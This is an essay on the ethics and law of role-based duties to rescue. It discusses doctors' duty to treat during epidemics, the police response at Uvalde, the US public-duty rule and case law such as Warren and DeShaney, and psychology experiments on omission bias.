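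In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, McConnell (2020), in *Balancing the duty to treat with the duty to family*, roughly estimated that frontline staff each had about a one in 1,000 chance of dying from catching the virus at work. He assumed that a fifth of them would catch it there and that 0.6 per cent of those infected would die. Some countries did worse. Swazo and colleagues report that 92 doctors in Bangladesh had died by 2 August 2020. That was about one in 300 of the country's roughly 27,400 trained doctors, though some may have caught the virus outside work.

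Ethicists' opinions also shifted. HealthDay's *Pandemic Reignited Debate Regarding Physician's Obligation to Treat* (2024) reports that Braylee Grisel and colleagues reviewed 156 articles and found a surge during COVID-19 in writing that defended a doctor's refusal to treat.

### What a doctor agrees to on joining

Level-crossing keepers owe more than passers-by partly because they took on the work, and the most common argument about doctors relies on the same reason. In *Duty to Treat or Right to Refuse?* (1991), Norman Daniels compared doctors with firefighters and police officers, who know when they sign up that the work is dangerous. Doctors likewise learn in training that they may catch diseases from patients, and they could have chosen another career. He argued that they consent to a standard level of risk when they enter the profession, and that HIV usually does not exceed it.

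Daniels thought the consent had limits. In a passage that Civaner and Arda quote, he points out that hospitals keep pregnant staff and staff with weak immune systems away from certain patients, and infers that the duty includes only standard risks. This doesn't quite follow, because a hospital might move a pregnant nurse simply to give the task to whoever faces the least danger. Some limit is still plausible.

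Malm and colleagues raise several objections to implied consent. People don't consent to a danger merely because it is well known. A woman who walks home alone at night has not agreed to be attacked. Taking part in an activity implies consent to a danger only if the danger is a proper part of that activity, as infection arguably is when someone's job is to treat the sick. But medicine now has many specialties, and an eye surgeon or dermatologist may have chosen theirs partly to avoid serious infections.

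Silence also counts as consent only under certain conditions. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to starting an hour earlier next week, those who say nothing have agreed, provided they heard the question and could easily have objected. Most doctors never faced a comparable question about epidemics. Malm and colleagues contrast their situation with that of a specialist whose hospital contract requires her to treat dangerous infections, gives her extra pay if she has to stay in quarantine, and provides childcare. Few health workers have contracts like that.

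Suppose an American doctor qualified in 1978, a year after the AMA withdrew its last advice on epidemics. When AIDS patients arrive, she says that she never agreed to treat them. She can't refuse just because the disease is new, any more than a firefighter who joined before electric cars existed can refuse to put out a burning battery. She agreed to treat illness, including illness she might catch. But she could not have agreed to a much greater amount of danger than her teachers had led her to expect. Implied consent can therefore oblige her to treat patients with HIV, if Daniels is right about the size of the risk, but it gives much weaker support to a duty to nurse Ebola patients without protection. Lipworth (2020), in *Beyond Duty*, makes a similar contrast with soldiers, who expect grave danger when they enlist, while many health workers do not expect it in their jobs.

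Staying in medicine once she knew about AIDS does not show that the doctor consented later. Silence means agreement only if objecting is reasonably easy, and leaving a career after years of training is not. Civaner and Arda make the same point about students who discover the dangers halfway through an expensive degree.

Their own survey gives mixed support to implied consent. In 2004 and 2005 they questioned doctors and dentists in Ankara, and 230 replied. About 55 per cent had known on entering their faculty that the work would increase their exposure to infection, and another 24 per cent had learned it during training. The remaining fifth had not properly known before they qualified. Yet only 5 per cent said they might have chosen differently had they known. Fewer than a third thought SARS went beyond the risk they had to accept, although most had chosen their careers before anyone had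 heard of it.

Civaner and Arda conclude that something other than consent must explain the duty, and that staff care more about protective equipment than about having been warned. The SARS answers could also support Daniels, because people who agreed in general terms to treat infectious patients would not need a separate warning about each new disease.

### Whether training increases the danger a person must accept

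Another argument bases the duty to treat on doctors' ability to help. That ability may be reason enough to treat a stranger in the street, but in an epidemic the question is whether skill can oblige someone to accept more danger than an unskilled person must.

Malm and colleagues think a doctor's training does not oblige her to accept more danger than other people. In their example, a child is drowning in a river three feet deep, and neither Bill, who is six feet five, nor Betty, who is four feet eight, can swim. Bill must wade in, but Betty need not, because the struggling child could knock her over and drown her. Both must help when the danger to themselves is minimal, and wading in is minimally dangerous only for Bill. In the same way, a doctor who knows how to use a respirator may have to enter a sickroom that a passer-by could avoid, but only because entering is safer for her.

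This reply overlooks that training also makes help more effective. The danger anyone must accept may depend partly on how much good they can do. A bystander who could save a whole ward by taking a one in 10,000 risk of death has a stronger reason to take it than one who could only hold a patient's hand. If so, skill can increase the danger a person must accept without creating a separate duty for doctors.

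A duty based on training would also apply to people who no longer hold the job, such as the retired surgeon on the aeroplane. Training helps to explain which doctors a hospital should ask first, but not why those who hold the job must face dangers that equally skilled people outside it may refuse.

### What pay and privileges can buy

Reciprocity looks like a more promising basis for the duty. If doctors owe the public something for their subsidised training and protected market, a doctor who stays at home in an epidemic is a free rider. Malm and colleagues regard reciprocity as the strongest ground after express consent, at least for physicians.

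But the people who receive least are often in as much danger as those who receive most. Imagine a consultant and a cleaner on the same COVID-19 ward. The cleaner earns little, no licence protects her from competition, and the public spent almost nothing on her training. If she owes only as much as she has received, she is permitted to leave long before the consultant is. Nurses also have weaker duties than doctors on this account, even though they spend longer at the bedside. A hospital can't run on consultants alone, as one junior doctor pointed out in a British study: "you need support from the nursing staff, even down to the cleaning."

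Malm and colleagues consider setting a threshold, so that everyone whose job brings enough benefits has the same duty. This would be easier to administer, but it would treat some people unfairly. For example, a newly qualified doctor with large debts would have to risk her life because older colleagues had benefited from their careers in medicine.

McConnell thinks that specialist doctors owe a great deal, nurses less, and care workers in old people's homes much less. Even so, leaving aside any family they might infect, he estimates that care workers should accept a one in 1,000 risk of death, given how many patients their work could save. He offers this figure as a judgement and does not derive it from what care workers receive. The emergency physician Kirsch, in *Heroism is Not a Plan*, objects that assigning such duties is far too easy for people "sitting safely at home typing on a laptop".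 The figure could be right even if its author is safe at home, but it is hard to see why a low wage should oblige care workers to accept any particular risk of death.

McConnell's practical proposal avoids some of this trouble. He suggests that where staff have weak duties, hospitals should offer temporary posts with higher pay, accommodation and priority medical care, and should state the danger openly. Anyone who took such a post would have expressly accepted the risk, so nobody would need to work out what duties she already had. But a cleaner who needs the money for rent may not be free to refuse.

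The same problem arises between countries. Reiheld points out in *Remembering the "Pan" in "Pandemic"* that health workers in poorer countries face epidemics with fewer resources and at greater risk. If duties depend on benefits received, doctors in these countries may have the weakest duty to treat, even though their patients need them most.

### Where a duty of care stops

During the SARS outbreak in Toronto, people often told health workers that they had a "duty of care", as though that settled what they must do. In *Virulent Epidemics and Scope of Healthcare Workers' Duty of Care*, Sokol (2006) called the phrase too vague at best and "ethically dangerous" at worst, because it can pressure staff into taking unacceptable risks without giving them a reason. A doctor has a duty of care to a patient with kidney failure, but that duty doesn't require her to donate a kidney.

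Sokol thinks how much danger a doctor must accept depends on the doctor's specialty, the usual dangers of the workplace, the good that treatment would do and the doctor's other obligations. An infectious-disease specialist must accept more danger than a dermatologist, and a doctor in Kinshasa more than one in rural Dorset. But the usual danger of a workplace can't set the limit alone, because a hospital that neglected safety for years would then increase what its staff owed. The usual danger is better treated as evidence of what doctors expected when they took the job.

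His hardest example comes from the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. A visiting physician found 30 dying patients in an abandoned hospital, some sharing beds with corpses. Sokol asks whether the last doctor had been right to leave. If infection was unlikely and treatment could do substantial good, the doctor may have been obliged to stay. But if there was no protective equipment and little anyone could do for the patients, leaving was justifiable.

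He compares the doctor with a lifeguard, who must try to save a swimmer 50 metres out but need not dive among hungry sharks two miles from shore. The comparison shows that the duty has a limit, but not where the limit falls between these two cases.

Kikwit also bears on whether a doctor's omission is as bad as an act. Suppose the last doctor could have stayed safe only by smothering the most infectious patient. Hardly anyone who excuses the doctor for leaving would excuse this, even if the patient would have died that day anyway. Danger can cancel a duty to treat much more easily than it can cancel the duty not to kill. So the act-omission distinction makes a difference when the danger is great, even for someone with a strong role obligation.

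### The doctor who goes home

Sokol also objects that the phrase "duty of care" ignores a doctor's other roles. She may also be a wife and a mother, and her duties in these roles can conflict in an epidemic. McConnell describes a frontline nurse who lives with his 80-year-old father. If the nurse has a 20 per cent chance of infection at work, and 15 per cent of infected people his father's age die, he could have as much as a 3 per cent chance of bringing home an infection that kills his father. That is about 25 times his own risk of dying.

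The danger to relatives differs in kind from the danger to oneself. A nurse who stays at home lets patients go without care, but one who goes to work and infects his father has given him the disease. The act-omission distinction therefore seems to favour staying at home. It can't settle the matter alone, since people may impose small risks on others for a good reason, as an ambulance driver does on the way to a patient, though a 3 per cent risk of killing someone is not small.

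A nurse can reduce the risk of infecting her family. McConnell quotes an Irish nurse who planned to undress in the laundry room after work, sleep in a bedroom nobody else could enter and sit six feet from her family. He thinks doctors and nurses probably have to take such precautions but badly paid care workers don't, so care workers who live with their families may often stay away from work. If a relative is extremely vulnerable and nothing would protect them, even a doctor may stay at home, though McConnell says she then owes society some compensation, perhaps free work after the epidemic. A relative who can decide for himself may also agree to take the risk.

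In *Healthcare workers' attitudes to working during pandemic influenza* (Ives, Greenfield and colleagues, 2009), one consultant doubted that staying at home would protect anybody, saying that children were more likely to catch a pandemic virus at school or in the shops. This is a good argument for a parent whose children mix freely with others, but not for a nurse whose father has stopped leaving the house, because the nurse could bring the virus home to him.

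### Protection as a condition of the duty

Many health workers who refused to work during COVID-19 objected specifically to treating infectious patients without proper masks and gowns. McConnell assumes that frontline staff with no prospect of protective equipment would almost certainly catch the virus, which raises his estimate of their risk of death to about one in 200. He thinks that even a strong duty to treat does not require them to take that risk.

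Bösenberg and Ueckermann go further and argue that staff owe care only if employers and governments provide adequate equipment, a safe workplace, clear rules for rationing treatment and psychological support. They find some basis for this in South African law, which gives people a right to emergency treatment and workers a right to a safe environment. Employees there may refuse work that poses a serious and imminent danger if the employer has failed to address it. If they have adequate equipment and still refuse, they may be guilty of misconduct.

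The AMA's ethics council takes a stricter view. It lists what hospitals owe their staff, including protective equipment, but concludes that a doctor's duty "ultimately overrides the failure of institutions or society". It also says that the duty is not absolute and that doctors should weigh the size of the risk.

These positions are closer than they sound, because a missing mask could matter for either of two reasons. It makes the work more dangerous, and it breaks the employer's side of a bargain. Suppose a hospital carelessly orders no masks, but a nurse has enough good ones of her own to be just as safe as if it had. She must work if only the danger matters, but may go home if the broken bargain releases her. It seems clear that she should stay and complain, since her patients are not to blame for the hospital's carelessness. The AMA is right on this point. But where no masks exist at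 all, the danger may excuse a doctor, no matter who is to blame for it.

In Bangladesh, the government suspended six doctors at a Dhaka hospital reserved for COVID-19 patients. Four had not reported for duty and two had refused to treat the patients. Their motives were unclear, though press reports suggested that they lacked protective equipment and feared infection. The government later withdrew the suspensions. Swazo and colleagues argue that doctors who have no protective equipment and have a family to protect may decline to treat COVID-19 patients, but must first assess and stabilise the patient and arrange a transfer. This seems a sensible compromise, at least where the first assessment is brief and another hospital will take the patient.

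Shortages of this kind have outlasted COVID-19. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preparedness Regarding Marburg Virus Disease Among Healthcare Workers* (2026) surveyed staff at public hospitals in north-west Ethiopia about Marburg virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever similar to Ebola. About 74 per cent of them considered their hospitals' infection-control policies inadequate, and fewer than a quarter had ever been trained in emergency preparedness.

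### What health workers think they owe

Surveys of health workers' beliefs are relevant to implied consent, because people can hardly have agreed to a duty they never believed they had, but such surveys can't establish what health workers ought to do. Malm and colleagues cite a survey by Alexander and Wynia (2003), who wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen American doctors. Only slightly more than half of those who replied thought they had a duty to treat patients in an outbreak of an unknown and potentially deadly illness, while 79 per cent thought doctors had a duty to treat people with HIV.

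Ives and colleagues studied why health workers feel obliged to work during an influenza pandemic. They spoke to 64 National Health Service (NHS) staff in the English West Midlands, in nine focus groups and five interviews with consultants. The staff included doctors, nurses, managers and 16 ancillary workers, such as cleaners. Most felt they should work through a pandemic, but their reasons differed. Doctors were the most likely to say that danger came with the profession. "You don't just work when the sun's shining," one consultant said. Others didn't want to let colleagues down, or thought it wrong to miss work without good reason, whatever the job.

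Some ancillary workers appealed to a general duty. One compared working in a pandemic with going to help somebody hit by a car. These workers had received the least from the health service, and they did not seem to think their duty depended on what they had received. But the comparison supports only a duty that everyone has, and that duty does not require a passer-by to run into heavy traffic to reach the victim.

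Participants also doubted that the NHS would look after them. They expected cheap masks, little information and no thanks, and several said that family came first. Since the participants were volunteers discussing an imaginary pandemic, the study can't show how many staff would turn up in a real one. In a 2005 survey of public health workers in Maryland, which Malm and colleagues also cite, almost half said they would not. The staff most willing to work were those who believed their own role mattered. This suggests that a hospital that wants its cleaners to come in should at least tell them why it needs them.

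### Who takes the risk that someone else refuses

A profession could meet its duty without requiring every member to take part. In *Invited Commentary*, written in the year of SARS, the surgeon McKneally (2003) described doctors as having a collective, implicit contract with society to provide care. If enough doctors volunteer, patients get treatment and the other doctors have not broken the contract. This would explain how a dermatologist can belong to a profession with a duty to treat Ebola patients without having that duty herself.

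Experts on the most dangerous infections disagree about letting colleagues opt out of treating patients. Roesner, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Obligations to Care for Patients Infected With Special Pathogens*, surveyed 40 clinical leaders at the 13 American centres that specialise in such diseases. They asked whether a clinician worried about safety should be able to refuse a patient even if others then had to work extra shifts. Only nine leaders would never allow this for a new pandemic influenza, and six would never allow it for a haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola. The others split fairly evenly between allowing it sometimes and always.

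People who have chosen such dangerous work are strikingly tolerant of colleagues who refuse it. They may think that a frightened clinician is unsafe, or that volunteers will always come forward in a unit like theirs. An ordinary hospital can't count on volunteers. The AMA's ethics council points out that when one person refuses a risk, a colleague usually has to take it. A doctor who stays at home may therefore owe an explanation to the nurse who covers the shift as well as to the patients. If volunteers run out, the hospital has to choose who will go in, and it would be unfair to leave the job to whoever is least able to refuse. The hospital could reasonably start with the specialists who accepted the most danger when they chose their field, and excuse those whose health or families put them at unusual risk.

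## The police officer at a school shooting: duties to the public and duties to a person

Police officers know when they join that the job can be dangerous, so they can't easily say, as some doctors can, that they never agreed to risk their lives. Many Americans therefore thought it obvious that officers should have gone straight in at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where an eighteen-year-old gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers on 24 May 2022. At least 370 officers came, according to the Associated Press' *Former officer acquitted in trial over Uvalde school massacre* (2026), but 77 minutes passed before a tactical team entered the classroom and killed the gunman. Prosecutors charged two of the officers.

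### The case against Adrian Gonzales

Gonzales belonged to the school district's small police force and was the first officer to arrive. In 2024, a Uvalde County grand jury indicted him on 29 counts of abandoning or endangering a child, one for each of the 19 children who died and 10 who survived (*The State of Texas v. Adrian Gonzales*). The grand jury alleged that Gonzales heard shots, learned roughly where the gunman was and had time to respond, but did nothing to engage, distract or delay him until the gunman had fired at children in two classrooms. It also alleged that Gonzales ignored his training to advance towards gunfire.

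Since the Columbine school shooting of 1999, when officers waited outside, police forces have expected the first officer on the scene to go in without waiting for a team. Uvalde's school officers had completed training in this approach two months before the attack, according to the Texas Observer's *Uvalde Trial Raises Question of Whether Police Stop School Shootings*. Investigators told the jury that Gonzales stayed by his patrol car for nearly four minutes, during which the gunman entered the school. Melodye Flores, a former teacher's aide, testified that she told him several times where the gunman was heading and that he "just stayed there".

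In Texas an omission is a crime only if the defendant had a specific duty to act. Reason's *Uvalde Cop's Acquittal Shows Why It's Hard To Criminalize Failing To Stop* (2026) explains that prosecutors relied on two articles of the state's Code of Criminal Procedure. One requires officers to prevent an offence that someone is about to commit in their presence or view. The other requires them to prevent a threatened injury they have heard about, if they can. Jason Goss, a defence lawyer, told the jurors that Gonzales never saw the gunman and that the law did not require him to go looking. The special prosecutor, Bill Turner, thought Gonzales had done wrong by not putting himself in the gunman's presence.

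Turner has the better moral argument. A lifeguard who misses a drowning isn't excused because she was facing the car park. But Goss was right that jurors have to apply the law as written.

The defence also pointed out that Gonzales went into the school with several other officers minutes after arriving, and that they retreated when the gunman's shots grazed two of them. He then helped children in other classrooms escape through windows. Four more officers had reached the school at almost the same time as Gonzales, and his lawyers said that three of them, unlike him, were in a position to see the gunman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former Uvalde officer acquitted for response to 2022 school shooting*. The jury acquitted him on every count on 21 January 2026, after a trial of nearly three weeks and seven hours of deliberation.

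### What the acquittals can show

The Associated Press' *Officer's Acquittal Brings Uvalde Attack's Other Criminal Case to the Forefront* (2026) quotes Jesse Rizo, whose nine-year-old niece Jackie Cazares died at the school, on the message he took from the verdict: "If you're an officer, you don't have to do anything." His anger is easy to understand, but the jurors could have acquitted Gonzales without believing that. They gave reporters no reasons, though one of Gonzales's lawyers said that jurors had talked to him about "gaps" in the case.

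The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a juror thought it 80 per cent likely that Gonzales knew where the gunman was, and 80 per cent likely that Gonzales had time to delay him. If the two are independent, the chance that both were true is 64 per cent. She would have to acquit, even though she thought Gonzales had probably failed the children. She would also have to acquit if she was sure he had behaved badly but doubted that the gunman was ever in his "presence".

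The number of officers at the school makes it harder to know what difference Gonzales could have made, and it makes the decision to prosecute only two people look unfair. But it doesn't show that he had no duty to act in the first minutes, when hardly any other officers were there. If five lifeguards ignore a drowning swimmer and their employer sacks only one, that lifeguard can complain of unfair treatment, but she still ought to have swum out.

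A Florida jury had reached a similar verdict in June 2023. Scot Peterson was a sheriff's deputy posted at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, where a gunman killed seventeen people in 2018. Prosecutors alleged that Peterson failed to confront the gunman, and charged him with seven counts of felony child neglect and three of culpable negligence. The neglect charges required them to show that he was the students' "caregiver". A juror could easily think that Peterson should have gone in, but that an armed deputy is not a caregiver in the way a parent is. In both states prosecutors were adapting laws that they normally use against parents and other carers.

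Jurors may also have felt that an officer can have a duty to risk his life without deserving prison for being too frightened to do it. In *Law Enforcement, Role-Based Duties, and Bodily Autonomy* (2022), the philosopher Megan Fritts finds it very plausible that a job can create such a moral obligation. She is less sure that the law may enforce it, because people may not be able to sign away control over their own bodies. As she says, soldiers are an awkward exception, since few people object when an army punishes volunteers who refuse to fight.

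The case is a poor test of the act-omission distinction because the gunman wanted the children to die, whereas even on the prosecution's account Gonzales did not. This difference in intent could help explain why Gonzales faced at most two years in prison on each count, far less than a killer would, and why hardly anyone would consider him as culpable as the gunman. A fair comparison would use an officer who stayed by his car because he hoped the gunman would succeed, and that officer seems much closer to a murderer.

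### The police chief and the parents outside

The other defendant, Pete Arredondo, was the school district's police chief. He faces ten counts of the same offence, but The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the grand jury accused him of giving directions that delayed the response, whereas it accused Gonzales of failing to act. Arredondo has pleaded not guilty. He says he followed his training and did not consider himself the commander that day, according to ABC News' *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 22 February 2027, as ABC News' *Former Uvalde school police chief's court appearance postponed due to Texas flooding* (2026) reported in July. Both sides are suing to make federal border agents testify, and his lawyer has said this could take until the middle of 2027, so the trial may be delayed.

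A person commits the offence by an act or omission that "places a child" in imminent danger. Arredondo asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that the children were already in danger from the gunman, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Uvalde school shooting*, but the judge refused. His argument resembles the common-law distinction between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. It has some force for an officer who merely waits, but less for a commander who tells other officers to wait when they would otherwise have gone in, because the children are then worse off than if he had not been there.

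Under McMahan's account of withdrawing aid, such an order would still count as letting die, since the commander is withholding his own force's help. Stopping other people from helping is different. Reason's opinion piece *Uvalde Police Timid, Bungling During School Shooting, New Records Reveal* describes officers outside the school blocking parents who were ready to intervene, at least two of whom were armed. Because this help came from the parents and not the police, blocking it looks more like the act of Lord Goff's intruder, who switched off a machine that somebody else was running. There are good reasons to keep armed parents out of a school, since they might shoot a child or be mistaken for a second gunman, but those reasons are much stronger if the police are about to go in themselves.

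### A duty to the public at large

Families who want compensation rather than a conviction face a different obstacle. American judges have repeatedly held that the police owe protection to the public as a whole and not to any particular person, most famously in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981).

Early one morning in March 1975, two men broke into a house in Washington and raped Miriam Douglas. Carolyn Warren and Joan Taliaferro, who lived upstairs, heard her screams and called the police, who told them that help was coming. One officer drove through the alley behind the house without stopping. Another knocked at the front door and left when nobody answered. The women called again and were told the same thing, but this time the police sent nobody. Thinking that officers might now be in the house, they shouted down to Douglas, which alerted the attackers to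 their presence. The men held all three women captive for fourteen hours, beating and raping them.

The judges dismissed the women's claim for damages without a trial. They reasoned that a city that sets up a police force takes on a duty "only to the public at large", and that elected officials, not juries, should decide how to use its limited resources. They warned that otherwise a court might have to decide whether firefighters had pointed their hoses correctly, or whether a teacher had taught English well enough. A dissenting judge in an earlier New York case had mocked the rule, saying that because the police owe a duty to everybody, they owe it to nobody. The *Warren* majority answered that the public can enforce the duty by disciplining or prosecuting officers. Washington officers could go to prison for two years for failing to arrest lawbreakers. The trial of Gonzales was a public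 remedy of this kind.

Judge Kelly, dissenting in part, accepted the general rule but would have let some victims sue. She thought the police owed a duty to a particular person if they had been in contact with her and had given her assurances she reasonably relied on. Kelly cited a New York case won by a mother who had seen a police crossing guard at a busy junction every day for two weeks, taken a job, and begun sending her child to school alone. A taxi hit the child on a day when the guard was ill and the police had sent no replacement.

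By this test Warren and Taliaferro had a case, but Douglas, who was in the most immediate danger, did not, because she knew nothing about the telephone calls. The small child at the level crossing who has never heard of the gatekeeper is in a similar position. Kelly could have said that the other two women relied on the police for Douglas as well as for themselves, since they might otherwise have tried to find help for her elsewhere.

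The rule survives in Washington, where the city's council wrote it into law in 2016 as judges were preparing to reconsider it. In *Hoodbhoy v. District of Columbia* (2022), Judge Easterly of the D.C. Court of Appeals called the rule "analytically bankrupt" but agreed that she had to apply it. Under the decisions the court reviewed, an emergency call does not create a duty to the caller, and the students and teachers of a particular school count as a segment of the public rather than as individuals. Being inside the building would therefore probably not have given the children at Robb Elementary a claim in Washington.

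Federal constitutional law gives victims little more. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, social workers in Wisconsin had recorded their suspicions that a father was beating his small son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father later beat Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that the Constitution limits what the state may do to people but does not guarantee them protection from one another. The state must look after those it holds in custody, such as prisoners, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves. But Rehnquist thought the state had left Joshua no worse off than if it had never stepped in.

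Justice Brennan dissented. Wisconsin had told doctors, neighbours and the police to pass their suspicions to one department, and each of them did. Brennan argued that a state that cuts off other sources of help and then refuses to help cannot "wash its hands" of the result. This extends the idea of reliance beyond the victim, because the people who might have rescued Joshua relied on the department to do it, even though Joshua himself relied on nobody. In *Allison*, by contrast, the D.C. Court of Appeals held the city immune even if its officers had interfered with civilians' rescue efforts and left the victims worse off.

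Brennan's reasoning fits a school well. The law requires children to attend, and schools teach them to hide quietly during an attack and wait for help. The Uvalde district attorney told the jury that the children had done that. But federal appeals courts have generally declined to treat compulsory schooling as custody.

*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) concerned a restraining order that Jessica Gonzales, who has no connection with the Uvalde case, had against her estranged husband. It was printed with an instruction to the police to use every reasonable means to enforce it. One evening in 1999 he took their three daughters. She repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, for help through the night, but they did almost nothing, and he murdered the girls. The Supreme Court ruled against her 7–2. Justice Scalia doubted that the police had lost their discretion over whether to enforce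 the order. He added that even if Colorado law did require them to act, that would not necessarily entitle Gonzales to enforcement, because a legislature can impose duties on officials for reasons other than benefiting a particular person.

### The ambulance that took forty minutes

English judges reached a different result when the rescuers were an ambulance crew. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor visiting Tracey Kent during a severe asthma attack rang for an ambulance. The London Ambulance Service accepted the call and said an ambulance was on its way, but the ambulance took about forty minutes to arrive, with no good explanation. Kent stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. Her doctor said she would have driven Kent to hospital herself if she had known about the delay.

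The Court of Appeal held that the ambulance service owed Kent a duty of care. Lord Woolf thought the service was more like a hospital than a police force, because it had agreed to fetch one named patient. He accepted that a shortage of ambulances or a more urgent call elsewhere could have made a difference, but the case involved neither. In Washington, by contrast, the public-duty rule covers emergency medical crews too.

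Warren and Taliaferro would have had a good case on Woolf's reasoning, because the police accepted their call, promised help and sent officers to the door. But English judges have not extended that reasoning to the police in this way. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty in negligence to Joanna Michael, who had dialled 999 to report that her former partner was threatening to kill her. He murdered her before officers arrived. The majority noted that the call handler had not promised how soon they would come.

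The legal scholar Roderick Bagshaw argues in *The Duties of Care of Emergency Service Providers* that there are strong policy reasons for extending the emergency services' duties. He asks whether a chief constable should pay damages if a constable watches a child drown in a puddle. It would be hard to defend that constable by citing limited resources.

### Whom the officer fails

A rescuer owes a duty *to* a particular person if breaking it wrongs that person, who can demand help beforehand and an apology afterwards. Philosophers say that this person has a claim to the help. A role can require someone to help people without giving any one of them such a claim. Suppose a relief worker has a hundred blankets for a camp of three hundred equally cold people. Nobody in the camp can insist on getting one, but the worker has failed to do his job if he leaves the blankets in his van and goes to his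 hotel.

Police owe much of their work to no one in particular. No resident can insist that a patrol car pass her house tonight, because every other resident has as good a reason to want it. The *Warren* judges' arguments about resources are convincing in such cases, but they are much weaker once an officer is outside a building where people are dying and has nothing more urgent to do. Similarly, a relief worker with one blanket left who meets a man freezing by the road, with nobody else in sight, can no longer say he owes the blanket to no one in particular.

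A school officer owes a duty to the students themselves, as well as to the district that pays him and the people of Texas. Imagine two officers at different schools who both sleep in their cars all morning. Nothing happens at one school, but at the other a gunman kills a girl. Both officers have cheated their employers in the same way. But the girl's parents have a complaint that parents at the other school and a taxpayer in El Paso do not. Even if the district forgave its officer, the girl's parents would not be bound to forgive him.

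Perhaps the parents have suffered a greater loss but don't have a different grievance. People often lose something when someone breaks a duty that wasn't owed to them. A woman whose café opposite the school fails after the shooting has lost something because the officer slept, but it would be strange for her to demand an apology from him. The girl's position is different because the district posted him there to protect children.

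Mr Justice Wright reasoned in much the same way about the gatekeeper Pittwood. He took "the public" to mean each person on the road, while the *Warren* judges took it to mean nobody in particular. The two decisions are legally compatible because Wright was trying a man for manslaughter and the *Warren* judges were deciding whether victims could sue. But a rule about who may sue for damages doesn't determine whom an officer has wronged.

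Rizo told JURIST (*Texas court acquits Uvalde police officer on charges tied to 2022 school*, 2026) that families "entrust" a school officer to do what is right. That trust strengthens the children's complaint against the officer, but they would have one even if their parents had never heard of him, because they depend on him much as Moreau's soldiers depend on their commander. The trust also helps explain why people expect more of a school's own officer than of a border agent who happens to be driving past.

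The children are owed a reasonable attempt, since no officer can promise to save them. An officer who never tries therefore wrongs them, even if it later turns out that he could not have stopped the gunman. Because the duty is only to make a reasonable attempt, one officer can owe it to hundreds of children without owing the impossible. If gunmen attacked two schools at once and he could reach only one, he would not wrong the children at the other by going where he could do the most good.

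## Experiments on how people judge omissions by people in responsible roles

Most people seem to think worse of a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown than of a tourist who does the same. Judges and philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to such cases, while psychologists test other people's reactions by giving volunteers short stories and changing one detail at a time, such as whether somebody acted or kept quiet, or that person's relationship to the victim.

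### Pepper in the salad dressing

The classic experiment involves no professional role. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 University of Pennsylvania students about John, a club tennis player who is due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. At dinner the night before, John hopes Ivan will eat the dressing and sleep badly. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

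The students rated John's immorality on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven of them (65 per cent) thought his silence less bad than his recommendation, and only one thought it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect a man she knows, and either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68 per cent) judged her silence more leniently than her lie. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias.

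The students also explained their ratings in writing. One wrote, "John doesn't plant the seed, he just lets it grow." Some said that it wasn't John's responsibility to warn Ivan. Some of those who saw no difference between lying and silence said that the witness had a duty to report the truth. So even in stories about people with no relevant job, some students linked their leniency to the absence of a duty to speak.

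Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. The original students had read all the endings side by side, which might have encouraged them to look for a difference, so this time each participant read only one ending of each story. Participants still judged the act more harshly than the silence, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means about two in three people who read about the act judged it more harshly than the average person who read about the silence.

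Participants also thought that John and the witness intended the harm more when they acted, although both versions of each story describe the same thoughts. Part of the gap may therefore reflect suspicion about motives. A fair test of the act-omission distinction has to keep perceived motives the same, and the original experimenters had tried to do this in a follow-up in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, only 10 still thought the recommendation was worse.

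The order of the questions also matters. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) asked 151 students about twelve offences, from theft to euthanasia. The students judged the omission clearly less wrong than the act for eleven of them. But when students judged the acts first, the gap disappeared for four offences, including euthanasia. Perhaps people who have just condemned an act find it harder to excuse the matching omission. Omission bias is therefore common, but not everybody shows it in every case.

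### Keeping quiet to a friend

In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments to test whether relationships change how people judge acts and omissions. They varied how close two people were, such as friends or strangers, and whether one was the other's superior or equal. Participants judged each harm both as an act, such as lying, and as an omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth. They judged the acts worse overall, and the gap was larger when the person's role carried little responsibility for the victim.

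In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) reports how participants judged a car seller who knew about a potential problem with the car. They thought keeping quiet about the problem was worse if the buyer was a friend than if the buyer was a stranger, but they thought lying about it was almost equally bad in both cases. Friendship therefore narrowed the gap between lying and keeping quiet by making people judge silence more harshly.

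It is less clear whether responsibility can close the gap completely. Haidt writes in *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt*, a list on his website, that the difference "goes away" when someone's role requires them to look out for the victim. In the abstract of the original article, he and Baron report only that the difference was greater in low-responsibility roles. This more cautious statement is safer to rely on, and it supports the claim that a responsible role shrinks the gap, but not the stronger claim that the act-omission distinction doesn't apply to people in such roles.

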